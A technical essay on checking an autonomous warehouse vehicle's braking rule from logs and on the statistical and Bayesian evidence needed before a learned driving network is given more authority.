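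**Missing events** do the most harm when the lost record is an alarm, because losing even one can hide a violation. If the log loses a braking record instead, the program reports a false violation and someone investigates. An exact duplicate of a record is harmless for the braking rule. In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) study which properties a monitor can still check when records are lost, repeated, corrupted or out of order. They mention drones whose lost telemetry caused false readings, so engineers had to adjust the monitors by hand.

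If the records have consecutive numbers, a jump from 4,182 to 4,184 shows that one is missing. Numbering does not help if the software never created the record. The monitor should therefore write "no alarm" in every cycle without an alarm, so that a missing entry is not mistaken for one of these cycles. The team can add a separate rule that every cycle must have exactly one monitor result, and check it with the same tool. Any cycle that breaks this rule is undecided for the braking rule.

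Late records cause a similar problem. VeriMon requires timestamps in order, whereas *Runtime Verification over Out-of-order Streams* (2019) proves the correctness of a monitor that accepts records in any order. When checking a finished log, the team can wait for all the records and sort them. It should also note which version of the log it checked, because a late braking record could overturn the violation for alarm 2, and a late alarm could add a new violation. A late record cannot undo the proof that braking followed alarm 1.

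**Clock errors** can be much larger than 5 ms. Heinzl and Nissl cite a 2007 study of about 8,000 web servers, in which only about 74% of the clocks were within 10 seconds of a reference clock. They also stress the difference between when an event happens and when its record reaches the logging system. In the table's example, the alarm record waits 20 ms in a queue before it gets its timestamp, so the timestamp would be late even if the clock were perfectly accurate.

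Altered records are easier to detect if each record contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, because changing a record then breaks the link to the next. But anyone who controls the logging computer can write false records with valid fingerprints from the start, and Heinzl and Nissl point out that a forged series of times can be consistent. Sending the latest fingerprint to another machine every few seconds limits how much of the earlier log that person can rewrite. Heinzl and Nissl audited 38 papers on recent intrusion detectors and found that 28 either relied on the stored evidence being genuine or excluded its manipulation from their scope.

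**Sensor errors** can make a log wrong even if it is complete, punctual and authentic. Bollig shows that if a fault produces the same observations as normal operation, no monitor can detect it. For example, if the vehicle's log recorded only the command to brake, a run with a broken brake line could leave the same records as a run with working brakes. Recording the measured brake force and the wheel speed would reveal the difference.

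The formula for the braking rule gives the brakes 50 ms to reach full force after the measurements reach the monitor, but the switching distance of 11.49 metres allows only 45 ms (5 ms for the monitor and switch, and 40 ms for the brakes). A vehicle that stays at full throttle for the full 50 ms needs another 7 centimetres to stop, and can hit the obstacle at about 0.8 m/s while satisfying the rule. The limit in the formula should be 45 ms. With timestamps accurate to 1 ms, alarm 1 would still pass.

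The rule also holds in any log without alarms, even if the monitor was switched off. Lima and colleagues point out that explanations can help users notice when a rule is true for this reason. The vehicle needs a second rule requiring the monitor to raise an alarm whenever the distance left is at or below the switching distance. The team should also test each formula on logs with deliberate errors, such as a late response or a missing alarm, and confirm that the checker reports them.

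Logs record only past runs, so checking them cannot prove how future runs will go. Clean runs can support a statistical prediction about later ones, and how strongly they do depends on how many runs there were and how similar the later conditions will be. Logs from shadow operation are further limited because they lack the states the network would produce if it were in control.

### What an assessor may say

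Suppose the vehicle has driven for 40 hours with the network in control, within limits. The log contains 412 alarms. The checker finds that 411 satisfy the corrected rule and one is undecided, so it has found no violations.

It is still a poor argument for giving the network more authority. The vehicle approaches an obstacle about ten times an hour, so 412 alarms in 40 hours is roughly one per approach. The switch and the fallback worked, but they were needed on almost every approach because the network brakes too late. The braking rule covers only the response to an alarm, so the team needs a separate limit on the alarm rate.

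For the braking rule itself, the assessor could write:

> The logs cover 40 hours of driving with the listed vehicle, software and settings. They contain 412 alarms. After 411 of these, the brakes reached full force within 45 ms, allowing for timestamp errors of up to 1 ms. The other alarm is undecided because the log ends before its deadline. A checker with a verified algorithm evaluated the attached formula and found no violations. This result describes the vehicle's actual behaviour only if the logs contain every alarm, the timestamps are as accurate as stated, nobody altered the records, the sensors measured correctly, and the unverified software that reads the logs worked correctly. The attached tests support these assumptions. For the handover, the result shows that the fallback responded in time to those 411 alarms, but not that the network drives safely, that the monitor raised an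 alarm whenever it should have, or that the fallback will respond in time in future.

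## Deciding when there is enough evidence to extend authority

Suppose none of the roughly 400 approaches in those 40 hours of logs ended in a collision, and the team must decide whether the network may drive faster than 15 km/h. The record is good evidence of safety only if an unsafe vehicle would probably have collided at least once in 400 approaches, and only a very unsafe one would.

### What a run without failures supports

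If each trial fails with probability *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a bound at 95% confidence, the team finds the value of *p* at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the left side is close to e^(−*np*), and e⁻³ is about 0.05. The bound is therefore

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

After 400 approaches without a collision, the collision probability could still be as high as 3/400, or about 1 in 130, which is far above the vehicle's limit of 1 in 100 million.

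The same rule gives the required length of a test in advance. Showing that the probability of failure is at most 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 trials without a failure. Showing that a component fails at most once in a billion hours, on average, takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or 340,000 years. To show that the vehicle meets its limit of one collision in 10 million hours, a fleet of 20 would have to drive day and night for 170 years without a collision.

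The 95% confidence level means that a vehicle worse than the bound would pass the test at most one time in 20. A network that meets its limit can also fail. Supporting the network's limit of one dangerous output per 100,000 approaches takes 300,000 approaches without a dangerous output. A network with a third of the permitted rate has a 63% chance of producing at least one in that many approaches, and a network with a tenth of the permitted rate still has a 26% chance.

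A team can plan a longer test that allows one failure, which takes about 4.7/*p* trials instead of 3/*p*. It has to choose the longer test beforehand, because if it lengthens the test only after seeing a failure, a network exactly at the limit will pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) makes the same point about complex software in general. The target in civil aviation was less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini thought this reasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. But nobody could demonstrate that the software met the target before the aircraft entered service.

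Repairing faults as they appear does not solve the problem, because the frequent faults appear first and the rare ones remain. After 40 failures in one command-and-control system, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated mean time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their earlier conclusion but denied having set a fixed numerical limit. How much a team can demonstrate depends on the system and on the evidence the team can collect.

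Kalra and Paddock calculated in a RAND report that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers in the United States. A hundred cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would need more than twelve years to cover that distance.

### Bayesian approval

The calculation so far does not use anything the team knew before the test. Bayesian inference represents that knowledge as a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and updates it with each test result. It gives the probability that the system meets its requirement, which is closer to what an approver wants to know.

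Jiang and Yang (2026, *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*) tried this on controllers trained by trial and error to land a vehicle in a simplified two-dimensional simulator. A landing counted as safe only if the position, both speeds, the pitch and the contact of both legs were all within limits. They froze twelve controllers at different points in training and tested each on up to 100 landings with random disturbances.

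The rule approves a controller once there is a 95% probability that it lands safely at least 95% of the time. It rejects the controller once that probability falls to 5%, and allows no decision before the 30th landing. The prior is uniform, so the rule starts by treating every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely.

With a uniform prior and *n* straight successes, the probability that the true success rate is at least 95% is

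1 − 0.95ⁿ⁺¹

With a uniform prior, ten successful landings in a row give only a 43% probability that the true success rate exceeds 95%. Raising that probability to 95% takes 58 straight successes, one fewer than the classical rule requires. If one landing fails, the total number needed rises to 92.

The rule rejected nine of the twelve controllers, approved one, and left two undecided after 100 landings. One of the undecided controllers had landed safely about 96% of the time. A team that simply compared this figure with the 95% requirement would have approved it, but the probability that it met the requirement was 57%. The approved controller had a success rate of 99% and a 96% probability of meeting the requirement.

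The paper reports approval at landing 74, but under its own rule a controller passes at landing 58 with no failures or at landing 92 with one. The final probability matches 99 successes in 100, so the approval itself looks sound. Jiang and Yang did not measure how often their rule would approve a bad controller over many repetitions. A 95% success rate allows one unsafe landing in 20, so a rule like this suits the move from simulation to shadow operation much better than the move to full authority.

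### How earlier proofs and tests count

A stronger prior can shorten the test, but engineers can rarely justify a complete prior distribution. Choosing a convenient one adds assumptions that can determine the result when there are few or no failures. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) addresses this with conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure probability is no higher than some ambitious goal ε. The method then uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the lowest confidence after the test.

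With no failures in *n* trials, the confidence that the failure probability is at most *p* is then at least

θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

The worst prior assumes that a system that misses the goal is only slightly worse than the requirement, because such a system is the hardest to detect by testing.

Zhao and colleagues calculate how an assessor's prior confidence changes the 275 million miles required without a prior. If the assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the car is a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough. If the assessor is only 10% confident, the requirement rises to 476 million.

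Suppose the goal for the vehicle's network is one dangerous output per 10 million approaches, a hundred times better than required. If the assessor starts with 90% confidence that the network meets this goal, the team needs about 75,000 clean approaches instead of 300,000. With 50% confidence it needs 297,000, which saves almost nothing, and with 10% it needs 519,000. No amount of testing can support a claim of a rate below the goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

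A failure greatly increases the mileage this method requires. If the claim is at most 4.1 deaths per billion miles and one death occurs, a uniform prior requires 1.15 billion miles, while the conservative method with 90% prior confidence requires 3.9 billion. In the worst case, that 90% is the prior probability that the car is nearly perfect. Such a car would hardly ever kill anyone, so the death is strong evidence that this car is not nearly perfect.

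A proof affects the calculation through θ. Zhao and colleagues suggest looking at what proportion of similar systems that engineers proved free of safety faults turned out to be free of them. But, as Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011, nobody collects figures on how often a "proved" property turns out to be false. They also argue that a proof supports the claim that the software has no faults, but doesn't directly support any particular failure rate above zero.

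The vehicle's switch and fallback have such a proof, so high prior confidence about collisions may be defensible. The network has no such proof, so its prior has to come from simulation and fault injection, and should be lower. The team must also avoid counting evidence twice. If it used 50,000 simulated approaches to justify the value of θ, it cannot also include them in *n*.

### Using each step to justify the next

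Even 75,000 approaches would require the network to drive for 7,500 hours before there is enough evidence to give it the authority to do so. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation*, address this by estimating the chance that the next limited period will pass without a mishap, rather than the failure rate over the system's whole life. If that chance is high enough, the period goes ahead, and completing it without a mishap justifies a longer one.

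Their simplest model needs one input, the prior probability *P* that the system has no dangerous design fault. If it has a fault, nothing is known about how often the fault causes a mishap, so the model assumes the worst. Let *u* be the chance that a faulty system would have got through the past period cleanly, and let the next period be *k* times as long. The chance of getting through that one too is

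[*P* + (1 − *P*)*u*ᵏ⁺¹] / [*P* + (1 − *P*)*u*]

The worst case is the value of *u* that makes this smallest. For *P* = 0.9 and *k* = 5, *u* is about 0.69, which corresponds to a fault rare enough to have probably stayed hidden so far but frequent enough to appear soon. The result is 0.94, so with 90% prior confidence, a clean period supports a 94% chance of no mishap over a period five times as long.

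If one vehicle has driven 500 hours without a collision, the next step can be 2,500 hours at that level of risk. Spread over 20 vehicles, that is 125 hours each, so a growing fleet reaches the limit sooner. In one of the paper's examples, five vehicles operate for two years and the prior is 0.92, which gives 95% confidence over the next 600 vehicle-months. Five vehicles would take ten years to reach that total. If ten new vehicles join every month, the fleet reaches it in about ten months. Adding only three a month for the first year extends this to 15 months.

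The assessor's confidence comes mostly from the prior. To be 95% confident about a future period as long as the past one, the assessor needs a prior of 0.82, or 0.95 for a period a hundred times as long. Bishop and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that their reasoning "does not create evidence out of thin air".

They consider the method best suited to vehicles with limited tasks in protected environments, such as a crane in a factory. As an example of a safety monitor simple enough to be free of faults, they describe one that detects a fixed obstacle with a laser and then brakes, which is very similar to the vehicle's switch. For a car on public roads, they expect the method to help only in the early period. A single mishap also reduces the confidence to zero, because it proves that the system has a fault.

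### Koopman's objection

Koopman (2022), in *Bootstrapping Safety Assurance*, argues that bootstrapping schemes like this expose road users to undue risk. The objection covers arguments from mishap-free miles, arguments that a system is "probably perfect" (the kind Bishop and colleagues make), and the phased release of updates. The slides for the talk, *Test-centric safety assurance* (2022), conclude that "safety testing" without a driver is unsafe and that bootstrapping will not fix this.

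Suppose the vehicle's true collision rate is one per 10,000 hours, a thousand times its limit. It has a 95% chance of completing the first 500 hours without a collision. That record then justifies 2,500 more hours, in which the vehicle has a 22% chance of a collision. The people nearby bear that risk, and checking the early record does almost nothing to protect them.

One reply is that the scheme at least limits the risk in advance. If *P* is right, the chance of a mishap over the system's whole life is at most 1 − *P*. But this limit depends on *P* being right, and early operation is too short to correct an overconfident prior.

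A team could also keep a human supervisor during the early steps. Koopman and Osyk (2019), in *Safety Argument Considerations for Public Road Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, require the safety case for supervised road tests to cover the failures the team expects and how well supervisors actually handle them. A supervisor who needs 1.5 seconds to react cannot help when the vehicle is moving at 10 m/s.

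Bishop argues that a team can claim more safety than testing alone supports by counting the repair of faults found in operation and outside protection against accidents. Unlike outside protection, which helps from the first hour, repairs help only after a failure has occurred, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad repair can do unlimited harm.

Koopman instead proposes bootstrapping on the safety case, the structured argument that the system is safe, rather than on testing. *Positive Trust Balance for Self Driving Car Deployment* (Koopman and Wagner, 2020) similarly combines testing with engineering rigour, feedback from operation and a transparent safety culture. On this view, the team would extend the network's authority because it has an argument for why the vehicle will stop at the new speed, and would use the driving to look for errors in that argument.

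The objection seems right for cars on public roads, where nobody can yet prove much about the whole system and bystanders have no say. It is weaker for the warehouse vehicle, provided the prior rests on a stopping proof whose assumptions have been tested and the team keeps people out of the aisle during the first steps at each new speed. Statistics alone still cannot determine how much risk is acceptable. Koopman's *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* calls a reduction in net statistical harm only the starting point.

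### When the trials do not count in full

All these formulas assume independent trials, unchanged conditions and an unchanged component.

Repeated trials of the same situation add little evidence. If the vehicle's 300,000 approaches consist of 10,000 different situations, each driven 30 times with the same result, the team effectively has 10,000 trials. The bound is then 3 in 10,000, 30 times the limit. The situations also have to occur in the test about as often as they will in service. If one approach in a hundred in service is towards a pallet in deep shadow, but the test contains none, the clean record does not show how the vehicle handles them.

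When conditions change, a team can still give its old evidence partial weight. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, calculate how much. In their example, a self-driving car that has operated in winter now has to operate in summer, when difficult situations make up 9% of the total instead of 14%. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no worse and, for each season, 80% confident that the car fails at most once in 10,000 situations.

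If a car has handled 200 summer situations without a failure and has no winter record, the confidence that it fails in at most one in 1,000 summer situations is 84%. Adding 1,000 failure-free winter situations raises this to 90%, about as much as 120 more failure-free summer situations would. Further winter driving adds less and less.

This method requires a reason to believe that the new conditions are no harder. Moving a vehicle from a crowded warehouse to a quiet one may meet that requirement. Raising the speed from 15 to 36 km/h makes the task harder, so each increase in speed needs its own trials. Evidence from the slower approaches carries over only for failures that do not depend on speed, such as software crashes.

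Failure counts must also distinguish between a monitor's two opposite mistakes, missing a danger and braking needlessly. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that if the logs record that the monitor was wrong but not which mistake it made, even a deliberately cautious analysis can be dangerously optimistic.

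A safe stop does not show that braking was necessary. Someone has to reconstruct what would have happened without braking, usually in a simulator, and the result depends on the simulator's model. For the 411 alarms with a timely response, the vehicle's team would have to replay the last seconds before each alarm and let the network continue driving.

### What survives retraining

Retraining violates the assumption that the component stays unchanged. Zhao and colleagues consider a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to support the claim in their earlier example, and calculate how many more miles it would need after an update. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, the car needs no more miles. If the assessor is 99% confident, it needs 19 million more, and at 80% confidence it needs 170 million more.

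The last figure is more than the old version needed from the start, because the assessor started out 90% confident that the old version met an ambitious goal, but believes only that the new one is probably no worse than the old. An assessor with separate evidence for the new version, such as a fresh set of simulations, would do better to state their confidence in that version directly.

It is hard to justify high confidence that a retrained network is no worse than the one it replaces. *Evolving Skill Modules under a Fixed Planner* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a release gate that compares each retrained robot skill with the version in use. In simulation, the gate rejected all twelve deliberately degraded versions, but with so few trials, its true miss rate could still be as high as 22% (at 95% confidence). It also rejected 22.5% of the sound versions. A separate detector, meant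 to trigger a rollback after release, caught nine of twelve.

In the same study, a safety shield removed 98 to 100% of violations on five of six tasks, but it did so by discarding the robot's actions, and the robot completed none of the tasks. A system can avoid violations by doing nothing, so the conditions for extending its authority must include doing its job.

After retraining, the vehicle's team can keep the hazard analysis, the requirements, the test scenarios and the recorded sensor data. The proofs and timing bounds for the monitor, switch and fallback still hold, as do the brake measurements. If the network's structure is the same, a short run is enough to recheck its timing. The team has to repeat everything that depends on the network's outputs: the stability certificate, the simulations, the shadow operation, the intervention rate and the count of clean approaches.

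The amount of driving needed to approve a new version of the network depends on the monitor. If the safety argument relies on the network producing at most one dangerous output per 100,000 approaches, every new version needs 300,000 approaches without one, or 30,000 hours of driving. If the monitor's guarantee holds whatever the network does, as in the theorem by Wan and colleagues, a new version cannot weaken the argument that the vehicle will avoid collisions. The team only has to show that the network drives well, for example that it triggers the switch on no more than one approach in 1,000. That takes 2,995 approaches without an intervention, or 300 hours, which a fleet of 20 vehicles can complete in 15 hours each.

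A monitor's measured catch rate does not carry over when the network it checks is replaced. Bishop and colleagues point out that nobody can estimate a monitor's effectiveness independently of the vehicle it protects. A monitor that caught 999 of 1,000 dangerous outputs from the old network may catch a smaller share from the new one, which may make different mistakes. A guarantee carries over only if it covers every command in every state.

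The limit of one collision in 100 million approaches still applies, and no feasible test can show that the system meets it. With such a guarantee, the limit becomes a requirement on the sensors, the brakes and the correctness of the proof. These are simpler than the network and change less often, so evidence about them can build up over years and many versions of the network, as long as new versions do not use them more harshly.

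### Extend, hold, reduce or withdraw

The team again sets the conditions for each decision in advance, and the table lists them. If the evidence fits more than one row, the most restrictive row applies. Extending authority takes thousands of clean approaches, but one late response by the fallback is enough to withdraw it. The proof ruled out late responses, so if one occurs, at least one of the proof's assumptions must be false.

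| Decision | When to take it | Example for the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Extend | The network meets every written condition at the required confidence, and tests confirm the monitor's assumptions for the wider envelope | After 2,995 approaches at 15 km/h without an intervention, and brake and sensor tests at 20 km/h, the limit rises to 20 km/h and a new count begins |
| Hold | Nothing has gone wrong, but there are too few trials, too little variety or events that remain undecided | After 400 clean approaches, or with one unexplained gap in the log, the vehicle continues at 15 km/h |
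| Reduce | The network breaks a performance limit, the conditions get harder or a new version arrives, while the monitor and fallback work as specified | If the switch acts on almost every approach at 20 km/h, the limit returns to 15 km/h and the network goes back to training. A retrained network repeats simulation and shadow operation first |
| Withdraw | A collision occurs, the fallback acts late, a monitor assumption proves false, or the logs can no longer show what happened | The old software drives until the team finds the cause. If the fault is in the brakes or in a sensor that the old software also uses, the vehicle stays parked |
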